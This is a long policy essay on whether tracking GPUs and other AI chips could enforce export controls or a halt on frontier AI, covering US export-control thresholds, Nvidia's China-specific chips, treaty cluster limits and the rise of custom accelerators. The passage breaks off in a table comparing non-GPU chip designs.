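# Can Tracking GPUs Stop AI Development When New AI Chips Keep Appearing?

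## What chip tracking is, and the objection to it

Chip tracking means recording where the processors that train and run AI models are, who owns them and, in stricter versions, what the owners do with them. Governments already do some of this when they license exports of powerful chips and try to find out where the shipments end up. Researchers who want AI development to slow down or halt have proposed going much further, up to a worldwide inventory under joint inspection. They reason that training a leading AI model takes thousands of these processors, so a record of where the processors are would show who could be training one.

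A common objection is that companies keep releasing new AI chips, so any list of controlled chips goes out of date, and a government that wanted to keep up would have to monitor every chip factory in the world. Whether that follows depends largely on how AI chips are made and what the tracking is for.

### From a design to a data centre

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, work out a chip's circuits in software. They send the design file to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The fab prints the circuit patterns onto the wafer layer by layer, using extreme ultraviolet light for the finest ones. Technicians then test the wafer and cut it into dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the calculations.

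A die on its own is not much use for AI, because it can calculate far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which other factories make by stacking memory dies. A packaging plant joins the processor die and several of these stacks closely in one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers mount the finished chips on boards, often eight to a machine. Data-centre operators install the machines by the hundred or the thousand, with the power, cooling and fast network links that let them work together on one job. The company that trains a model on these machines may own none of this equipment, since many developers rent it.

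In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring at nearly all of these points, from the fabrication of processors and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to sale and installation. They leave out chip design, presumably because a designer can change the design file without anyone outside the building noticing. But turning the new file into ten thousand working chips still takes a fab, a supply of memory and a packaging plant. Much of the dispute over chip tracking is about how much that helps the trackers.

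### GPUs and custom accelerators

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a programmable parallel processor. Engineers developed it to draw images, which requires repeating the same small calculation for millions of pixels, and it also turned out to suit neural networks. A custom accelerator is an AI chip that a company designs for its own workloads, such as Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) or Amazon's Trainium. Its designers leave out the graphics hardware and much of the general-purpose flexibility, and use the space for what their own models need. This makes the chip less convenient to use, since software for Nvidia's chips must be adapted to run on a TPU.

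The underlying arithmetic is the same. A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called matrices, and training or running it consists mostly of multiplying them. Multiplying a matrix with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns produces m × n results. Each result takes k multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is roughly 2mkn operations, or two trillion for two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices. Nvidia's H100, the GPU that researchers commonly use as a unit of computing capacity, can do about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so this multiplication would take it at least two milliseconds.

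Both kinds of chip reach such speeds with large arrays of circuits that do little except multiply and add. In a TPU, the array is a grid in which numbers pass from cell to cell, while a data-centre GPU has many smaller matrix units spread among its programmable cores. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips, whoever designed them, by their matrix-multiplying circuits and unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.

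"Tracking GPUs" is therefore a slightly misleading phrase. When the H100 was new, an Anthropic employee writing in Asterisk in a personal capacity named both GPUs and TPUs as the hardware behind nearly all state-of-the-art models. A scheme that tracked only GPUs would have missed TPUs from the start, even if no one had invented a new kind of chip.

### Why follow the chips

Chips are easier to track than datasets or algorithms because they are physical objects made in factories. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm in minutes and send it abroad, and nobody can recall the copies. In a 2020 passage that Asterisk quotes, OpenAI researchers described the materials of a chip as "countable, trackable, and inspectable".

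The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* breaks the case for computing power down into five properties:

- It is necessary. The amount that goes into training frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- It is detectable, because large-scale training happens in large data centres.
- It is excludable, meaning that a government can keep a physical chip out of someone's hands in a way it cannot with an idea.
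- It is quantifiable, for instance in operations per second.
- It is concentrated in few companies. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Some of these properties will last longer than others. Chips will always be objects that someone can count, but frontier training may not always need so many of them, and one company may not always make most of them. There are already exceptions to the latter in China. High prices also help the trackers, for as long as they last. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone owns a worrying number of them unintentionally.

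The simplest tool is a chip registry. In the version described in Asterisk, a database lists each chip's owner alongside the unique number that manufacturers already put on the chip, and an agency updates the entry whenever the chip changes owners, breaks or is retired. Governments keep similar records of cars and fissile material. A registry shows who owns a chip but not what it is being used for, so the same proposal also requires large training runs to be registered in advance, with some way of checking that the registrations are accurate.

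### What "stop AI development" can mean

People use "chip tracking" to describe schemes with at least three different goals, and a scheme good enough for one goal can be nearly useless for another.

US export rules aim to keep the best chips from a rival, above all China, while American companies carry on building. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had tightened the rules that same week, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Such rules can partly succeed, because a rival that gets some restricted chips still has fewer than it wanted. If a designer finds a gap in the rules, the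 exporting country loses part of its lead until officials close the gap.

Under a cap on large training runs, by contrast, rival states keep their chips but agree to limit how they use them, and tracking lets each side check on the other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one arrangement in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power confirms the notification before letting the work begin. Such a cap can still work despite small violations, but a secret stock of chips big enough for a forbidden run would defeat it, so the parties need a good estimate of the total number of chips as well as honest reports about the declared ones.

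Halting frontier development everywhere asks the most of any tracking scheme, since a single project in a single country could defeat it.

Scher and colleagues have written the most complete plan for such a halt, including the treaty articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states, and either could veto decisions of its technical body. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications), which is less than the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need inspectors' approval. Within 120 days, members would move every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s into declared facilities, where monitors could check its use. Scher and colleagues chose that size because sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the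 lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Monitors would follow new chips from fabrication to installation. Members would also restrict research into better AI methods, deny chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, and answer violations with sanctions or, if those failed, with action to disrupt the offending project. These measures might last for decades. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they say the political will is missing.

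We can see from their numbers how much the choice of aim matters. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and a tracking scheme missed 1% of them, 100,000 chips would be untracked. An exporter would consider 99% coverage a great success. Under a halt, however, the untracked chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three hours if someone could run them as one cluster at the efficiency the authors assume. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, but a thousand chips are far easier to hide and would need only twelve days.

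Governments are nowhere near adopting a halt, although they talked about AI more in 2026 than before. In September the United States and China agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "AI"), and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit he reported an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks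 contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of these items is a limit on training or a count of chips. Calls for a limit come from outside the two administrations. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the danger of humanity losing control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency", VOA reported. Trump has said he opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology. For now, only the aim of denying access to chips has working rules behind it, so the export rules are the best available evidence of how well chip controls hold up, even for people who want such controls for a different purpose.

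### The objection, step by step

No single critic is identified with the objection about new chips, but related arguments have been published. Hoefer (2025) criticised location tracking in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, calling the Chip Security Act, a US bill to make exporters verify where their chips are, "not currently a viable solution". The research firm SemiAnalysis came closer to the concern about factories in 2024, when it described two neighbouring Chinese chip plants joined by a bridge for carrying wafers. The US government had blacklisted one for its work on advanced chips, but the other could still import equipment because it officially ran only older processes. The firm suggested that the plants were sharing things over the bridge.

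Spelled out in full, the objection runs:

1. A tracking scheme covers specified types of chip.
2. Designers can make capable chips that fall outside the specification.
3. Those chips can replace the tracked ones for frontier AI work.
4. So anyone who wants the scheme to hold must track every fab.
5. Tracking every fab is infeasible.

If all five hold, chip tracking cannot stop AI development for long. But the argument is much stronger against using tracking to halt AI development than against using it to deny chips to a rival. A country that wants to stay ahead of China never had access to China's own fabs, and only needs those fabs to remain behind. Bessent says they are "probably many years behind", though he is not a neutral judge of his own government's policy.

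Much depends on what "specified" means in premise 1. A government can specify chips by product name or by what they can do, and a broader description leaves designers less room to get around it. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, supporters of the Chip Security Act have presented the bill as narrowly about data-centre GPUs. Taken literally, that phrase excludes TPUs. US export rules instead use measured performance, and regulators have had to change the measure as designs changed. Their experience, described next, tests premise 1 and shows how quickly designers do what premise 2 predicts.

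Premise 3 does not require the new chip to be as good as Nvidia's. If sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, about 130 of them could do it in ninety days. So could 1,300 chips a tenth as fast, if the network between them kept up. Using the weaker chip would mean fabricating, packaging and powering ten times as many units, and hiding them if the project is secret. Replacement therefore depends more on cost and visibility than on ingenuity. The section on new kinds of AI chip examines whether premises 2 and 3 hold for designs that are less like a GPU than a TPU is.

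The objection looks weakest, at first sight, in the step to premise 4. Many fabs make simple chips for cars and appliances on old processes and could not produce anything like an H100. A chip that escapes the definition still needs memory, packaging and a data centre, and monitors might catch it at any of those points. The section on monitoring factories covers how many plants matter, which is relevant to premises 4 and 5. The later section on following chips after they leave the factory is also relevant to premise 4, because it covers how much of the work a registry and location checks could take over.

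Premise 5 is hard to believe where a few cooperative companies own the relevant plants, but much easier to believe where a government builds its own fabs and lets nobody in. The section on factories and countries outside the scheme covers the second case. If chips do leave a factory unrecorded, tracking them depends on finding them later, so the section on undeclared chips examines whether tracking can still work when factory records are incomplete.

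Both sides of this argument assume that frontier AI will keep needing large numbers of specialised chips. If better methods reduce that need far enough, premise 3 becomes true of ordinary hardware, and tracking fails even if no one designs a new chip. This possibility is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. The section on needing less computing power discusses it further.

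## How US export rules redefined the controlled chip as designs changed

Chip companies can earn billions of dollars by selling to China, so US export rules have been a hard test of whether a government can define an AI chip in a way that designers cannot get around. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the definition, which since October 2022 has been entry 3A090 on its list of goods that need an export licence. A chip that reaches the entry's performance thresholds needs a licence, whoever designed it.

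A definition of this kind covers most new chips automatically. Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023 and its Blackwell generation in March 2024, and BIS did not have to amend its rules to cover either because both were far above the thresholds. Chips whose performance Nvidia deliberately reduced have been harder to cover.

### 2022: speed and links

Under the first version of 3A090, a chip needed a licence only if it met two tests. Its arithmetic speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to reach 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and leaving out traffic to memory, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said officials would refuse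 licences for China by default, and asked the public whether a "broader or different scope" would be better.

Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, scored 4,992 on the first test and exactly 600 GB/s on the second. In November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s and its arithmetic speed unchanged. In March 2023 it did the same to the newer H100 and called the result the H800.

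Slower links lengthen training because chips that share a job must keep exchanging results. Suppose a group of H100s spends 10% of each training step exchanging data and can do nothing else during that time. Cutting the links from 900 to 400 GB/s makes that part 2.25 times as long, so the whole step takes 12.5% longer. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores to move data. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall outside the US definition, but it was good enough for a training run that Scher and colleagues' treaty would forbid.

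The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to much the same view of the redesigned chips. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023), it wrote that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023, about a year after the A800 appeared.

### 2023: total processing performance and density

The 2023 rule dropped the link test. A chip could no longer escape by having slow links, and officials relied on arithmetic alone. They also fixed the method of calculation, since companies had complained that the 2022 text allowed several. The result is total processing performance (TPP):

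TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. On 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,980 trillion, and 1,980 × 8 is again 15,840. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed, so a designer gains nothing by quoting a different format. (Nvidia's data sheets also print figures twice as high, which apply to matrices with half their entries set to zero. The rule uses the figures for ordinary matrices.)

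The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The H100's die is about 814 square millimetres, so its score is 15,840 ÷ 814, or about 19.5. Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the score by adding cheap silicon with older, flat transistors.

BIS added density because it expected buyers to get round a limit on speed by "purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, and the density would still be 19.5. For chips meant for data centres, the two measures combine as follows:

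- A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is always controlled.
- From 2,400 up to 4,800, it is controlled if its density is 1.6 or more.
- From 1,600 up to 2,400, it is controlled if its density is 3.2 or more.
- Below 1,600, it is not controlled.

These limits imply a minimum amount of silicon for an uncontrolled chip. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs more than 750 square millimetres, nearly as much as the H100. A chip with a TPP of exactly 2,400 needs more than 1,500 square millimetres, but a lithography machine can print only about 860 in one exposure. A company that wants to sell a fairly fast chip without a licence therefore has to use a lot of expensive silicon.

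The rules leave a gap for low-scoring chips. Ten chips that each did a tenth of an H100's work would score 1,584 apiece and need no licence, although they would cost more to package and connect than one H100. Joining them in a single unit would not avoid the licence requirement, since BIS would add up their scores.

BIS also allowed some exports above the gap. In the two middle bands, a chip with a density below 5.92 could go to China if the exporter notified officials and they raised no objection within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres needed no licence if their TPP was below 4,800, because officials did not want to control ordinary gaming hardware. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, was above that limit. In December 2023 the company released a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, that was slightly below it.

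### The H20

The new rule covered the A800 and the H800. Within weeks, news emerged of a replacement, the H20, which Nvidia began selling in China in 2024. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its die is the same size as the H100's, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9. Both figures are below the relevant limits, which were 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density.

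The table sets the Chinese versions beside the chips they came from, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
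| H200 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 4,800 | 900 |

To make the H20, Nvidia disabled much of the H100's arithmetic circuitry, which still counts towards the chip's area. It restored the full-speed links that the H800 had lost, because the rule no longer limited them. It also used faster memory than the H100's, because no rule had ever limited memory bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is producing text. To write each token (a word or piece of one), the chip has to read all the model's parameters, its stored numbers, once. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that in 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 in about 21, so the H20 is faster for a single user, despite having less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed. Operators usually serve many users at once, and then one reading of the model serves all of them, while the amount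 of arithmetic grows with each user. By this simple estimate, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at around 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300.

For ordinary training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, it would take about seven H20s to replace one H100. But developers now also train models by having them generate huge numbers of attempted solutions and rewarding the good ones, and the H20 does well at generating the attempts.

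In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory itself to the same entry, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. The control was meant to slow China's own chipmakers, and Nvidia could still sell China memory already mounted inside an H20. In April 2025, almost seventeen months after the 2023 rule took effect, the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory or link bandwidth. SemiAnalysis had forecast that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s in 2024, equivalent to about 150,000 H100s if only arithmetic performance is counted.

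Nvidia designed around the letter too. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the company had a chip for China with ordinary graphics memory and a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit.

### What the redesigns gained and what they gave up

Premise 2 of the objection, that designers can make capable chips outside the specification, was true of the first two rules. A company that knows the exact threshold will design chips just below it, and can usually do so faster than officials can change the threshold.

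Still, the chips got worse with each round of rules, which left less to exploit. The A800 and H800 lost some link speed, which good engineers could largely work around. The H20 had 85% less computing power than the chip it was based on, and software can't restore that. The chip that followed the H20 letter also lacked high-bandwidth memory. This is a tolerable result for a government that wants to keep a rival behind, though faster regulation would have improved it.

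Officials took a year to restrict the A800 and longer to restrict the H20 because rewriting a rule takes time and because the government was weighing the lost sales. They did not have to discover the chips, since Nvidia sold them openly and published their specifications. The H20 letter shows that officials could act without a new rule once they had decided to.

The delay is much more serious for a cap or a halt. A new definition applies to future sales, and the H800s that reached China before November 2023 are still there. A treaty body that relied on thresholds like these would also have to record chips just below them, so that it could find those chips if it later lowered the thresholds.

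### Chips that Washington allowed

Redesign explains only some of the legal chip exports to China. In July 2025, three months after restricting the H20, the Trump administration said it would grant licences to export it, though the chip had not changed. In August, Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

The H200 is even more clearly controlled under 3A090, since its TPP of 15,840 is more than three times the main threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, left the definition of a controlled chip unchanged but changed how officials review license applications. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, they now decide case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as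 examples. Nvidia's Blackwell B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well above the limit.

The conditions leave little room for a chip tailored to China. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exports to China, measured in total TPP, may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers for the same product, so a chip made only for China would have an export limit of zero. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in the specifications since launch. BIS also counts any traffic between the chip and its memory as memory bandwidth unless it counts as link bandwidth, so a designer cannot hide some of it under another name.

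An accompanying 25% tariff fits the same products even more closely. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), it applies to chips within two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, one covering the H200 and the other the MI325X.

Licensing decisions, like chip redesigns, can change how much computing power Chinese buyers can get. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the new policy would let them have just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own factories would make that year. A million H200s can do as much arithmetic as nearly seven million H20s. Tang and Tran, of the Institute for Security and Technology, criticise the policy for easing China's shortage without making Chinese companies more dependent on American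 chips, which was its intended long-term benefit.

China did not take up the offer on anything like those terms. Mayer Brown noted that early in 2026 China's customs service held up H200s and officials told companies to buy them only if necessary. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by late November. The export rules did not cause this outcome, nor did the definition of a chip lead to the decision to license the H200.

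The US government has also abandoned a much broader control. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing for the most powerful chips to the whole world (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

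### Adding up the computing power

A Chinese company can use controlled chips without a redesign or a licence for China by renting them in another country. The rule that replaced the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centres count together. A data centre that already has the chips needs permission before it starts providing such access.

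The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster that size would reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in their treaty, in roughly fifteen days. The limit is therefore far too high to halt AI development, but it is low enough to hinder a leading Chinese developer, since DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s total about 32 million TPP.

A limit on total computing power makes some redesigns pointless, because a company that replaces one fast chip with seven slow ones still has the same total to declare. Scher and colleagues' limit of sixteen H100s, for example, is equivalent to 107 H20s. But someone still has to decide which chips count toward the total. The November rule requires a licence only for chips that 3A090 already covers, so a chip below those thresholds needs no licence under that rule.

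The same rule requires licences for shipments to the United Arab Emirates and, with some exceptions, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also restricts which designers' chips a factory may hand over without a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### The definition in the AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress may soon write its own definition. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, sorts chips into two groups. Exporting a "covered" chip to China or several other countries would require a licence, and officials would have to notify Congress 30 days before granting one. They would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip.

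The covered group includes everything in 3A090 and repeats its thresholds for TPP and density. It then adds the features that the H20 had exploited. A data-centre chip is covered, whatever its arithmetic speed, if it meets any of these tests:

- Its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 GB/s.
- Its link bandwidth is at least 1,100 GB/s.
- The two together come to at least 1,700 GB/s.

The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the first threshold. A designer could still keep a future chip just below that threshold, at 1,398 GB/s, but a chip with memory that slow would be a poor substitute for an H20 at generating text.

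The sponsors also tried to cover future designs by including any chip "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those in 3A090. This wording is harder to design around than a number, but it is also harder for exporters to interpret. BIS put a broad catch-all into the 2022 rule, and officials replaced it with a list of categories the following year, after companies said they might be unable to comply.

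The bill restricts a chip if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. The H200 meets neither condition, so officials could still license it. But for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, the bill uses much lower limits, essentially those of 2023. Nvidia could not avoid the restriction by designing a new chip with a TPP of 20,900, because new chips are restricted if their TPP is 4,800 or more. A new chip with the H20's specifications would be covered but not restricted.

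The bill excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, however fast they are, so its ban and notice to Congress would not cover even a very fast gaming card. BIS's own rule, which would continue to apply, caps that exclusion at 4,800 TPP.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a House version 42 to 2 in January. The Senate put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill, and the Trump administration commented on the text without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package, along with the Chip Security Act, according to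 Eastland. Both houses still had to pass the package. Eastland describes the current version as blocking Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, whereas the original text gave the ban no end date.

The original text would also limit changes to the bill's thresholds. BIS could not alter them until two years after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for AI competition with China, and then only after consulting Congress and winning a majority on an interagency committee. BIS could still extend the licence requirement to a new design straight away, because it writes 3A090 and the bill covers whatever is in 3A090. Loosening the limits, as officials did for the H200, would be much harder.

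## Whether new kinds of AI chip escape the definitions

Every chip that Nvidia redesigned for China was still a GPU. Other companies make AI chips that work differently, including some with no high-bandwidth memory and a few that calculate with light. According to the objection, such designs will fall outside a tracking scheme (premise 2) and then do the work of the chips inside it (premise 3). Whether they fall outside depends on how the scheme defines the chips it covers.

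### Four kinds of definition

The simplest definition is a list of product names. A customs officer can check a shipment against a list without measuring anything. But a list covers only products officials already know about, so a company can get around it by releasing a new model. A registry of "H100s and B200s" would need an amendment for every new generation of Nvidia chips.

Officials could instead name a kind of architecture, such as data-centre GPUs or AI accelerators, which would automatically cover later products of the same kind. But "GPU" leaves out all custom chips, and "AI accelerator" could include the small block of AI circuitry in a phone.

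A definition based on measured performance, like the US export control entry 3A090, covers any new chip design that is fast enough. Designers can still aim just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20.

The remaining option is to count the total capacity of a cluster, a group of chips that can work together. This removes most of the incentive to make each chip slower, but it is hard to apply at a factory or a border, where nobody yet knows which cluster a chip will join.

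### The limit of sixteen H100s

Scher and colleagues' treaty covers any cluster of chips that could train or run AI models if its total capacity is above the limit. They write in their notes to Article II, which contains the definitions, that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they avoid relying on one.

Sixteen H100s have a total processing performance (TPP) of 16 × 15,840 = 253,440. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work on a job together, or if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, faster than a home internet connection. Scher and colleagues give examples of clusters above the limit: three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a group of 32 v6e TPUs, and "every supercomputer".

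The last example matters because some supercomputers contain no AI chips in the usual sense. The article says that AI chips may include hardware designed for something else if people can effectively repurpose it, and researchers in Japan have done exactly that. In 2024 they released Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion parameters, which they had trained on 13,824 general-purpose processors of the Fugaku supercomputer. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, and they used 380 billion tokens:

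6 × 13 billion × 380 billion ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

Under the treaty, a run of that size would need inspectors' approval. Each Fugaku processor has a TPP of about 216, far below any export threshold, but 13,824 of them add up to nearly 3 million, or almost 190 H100s. The cluster limit easily covers them, whether or not a Fugaku processor counts as an AI chip. The limit would not cover Bitcoin-mining chips, however many there were, even though they come from modern factories, because their circuits compute only one cryptographic function and cannot multiply matrices.

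Under the article, a chip is advanced only if it was made on a process node of 28 nanometres or newer, and AI chips are a subset of advanced chips. This presumably excludes the simple chips in cars and appliances. It also means that 40 nm chips would never count, however many someone connected.

Nvidia's M40, a GPU from 2015, was made on a 28 nm process, right at the boundary, and performs about 7 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, a developer would need around 37,000 of them to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in ninety days. At 250 watts each, they would draw more than nine megawatts, about a hundred times as much as the 130 H100s that could do the same job. A modern design with dedicated matrix circuits would do several times better on the same process, but making it on a 40 nm process would lose some of that gain. The boundary therefore has some margin, but the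 boundary itself seems unnecessary, because a limit on operations per second would work just as well without it.

The treaty also has a quicker way to change its limits than the US government had when the A800 appeared. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the cluster limit for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from both the United States and China.

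Despite its cluster limit, the plan still needs a definition of a single AI chip, because monitors are supposed to follow new AI chips from fabrication, before any of them belongs to a cluster. Scher and colleagues leave that definition to an annex that somebody would have to write.

### How common custom accelerators already are

The research group Epoch AI uses company accounts, analysts' figures and its own study of data centres to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns the most, with computing capacity equal to about 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of that (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million).

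Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of capacity had been sold by the end of 2025, so Google's TPUs alone make up about a fifth of the total. A registry limited to Nvidia's products would miss those TPUs, along with the chips of Amazon and every other maker. That gap might be acceptable for export controls, since Google mostly keeps its TPUs in its own data centres, but a halt on frontier development would have to cover these chips too.

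AI server shipments are moving further towards custom chips. In January, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) forecast that servers with custom accelerators (ASICs) would make up 27.8% of AI servers shipped in 2026, and servers with GPUs 69.7%. In 2025, the shares were 20.9% and 75.9%, according to ServerNews' *TrendForce*.

Custom designs have a larger share when counting chips instead of servers. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects companies to ship almost 26 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027, about 15 million of them ASICs, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*. The forecast's growth rates imply that ASICs were about 46% of the total in 2026. On 1 December the firm cut its forecast for Nvidia by 500,000 chips, citing the November export rule and big customers' growing use of their own designs. The revised forecast gives Nvidia 33.1% of 2027 shipments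 and ASICs about 60%, with Google alone shipping more than 8 million TPUs, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*.

These are forecasts, and they count chips regardless of how powerful they are. The ASIC figure also seems to include Huawei's chips (discussed in the section on factories and countries outside the scheme). Still, if DIGITIMES is about right, a complete registry of Nvidia GPUs would miss two of every three AI chips shipped in 2027.

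So the objection is correct about any scheme that tracks GPUs by name. A performance threshold is much harder to avoid in this way.

### Nine designs tested

The table applies the definitions to nine chips that are not GPUs. It has no column for a list of Nvidia products because such a list would miss all nine. The architecture column shows whether a rule about "data-centre AI accelerators" would clearly apply to each chip. The TPP column gives figures to compare with the main US threshold of 4,800, and the last column shows how many of each chip it would take to exceed the treaty's cluster limit.

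The TPU and Trainium3 specifications come from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), and the others come from what the makers have published. The TPP figures for the Taalas and Loihi chips are rough estimates.

| Design | What it can do | Process node | HBM and advanced packaging | AI accelerator? | TPP | Chips to exceed 253,440 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
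| Google TPU v7 | Train and run models | 3 nm | Both | Yes | 36,912 | 7 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Train and run models | 3 nm | Both | Yes | 20,136 | 13 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (whole wafer) | Train and run models | 5 nm | No HBM; its own wafer-scale process | Yes | 250,000 to 2 million | 1 or 2 |
| Groq's first LPU | Run models | 14 nm | Neither | Yes | 6,000 | 43 |
| Taalas HC1 (one model fixed in hardware) | Run that model | 6 nm | Neither | Arguable | about 2,200 | about 115 |
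| Intel Stratix 10 NX (FPGA) | Mostly run models | 14 nm | Both | No | 1,144 | 222 |
| Lightmatter prototype (photonic) | Run small models | 12 nm, older for the optics | Packaging only | Arguable | 1,048 | 242 |
| Mythic M1076 (analogue) | Run small models | 40 nm | Neither | No | 200 | Does not count |
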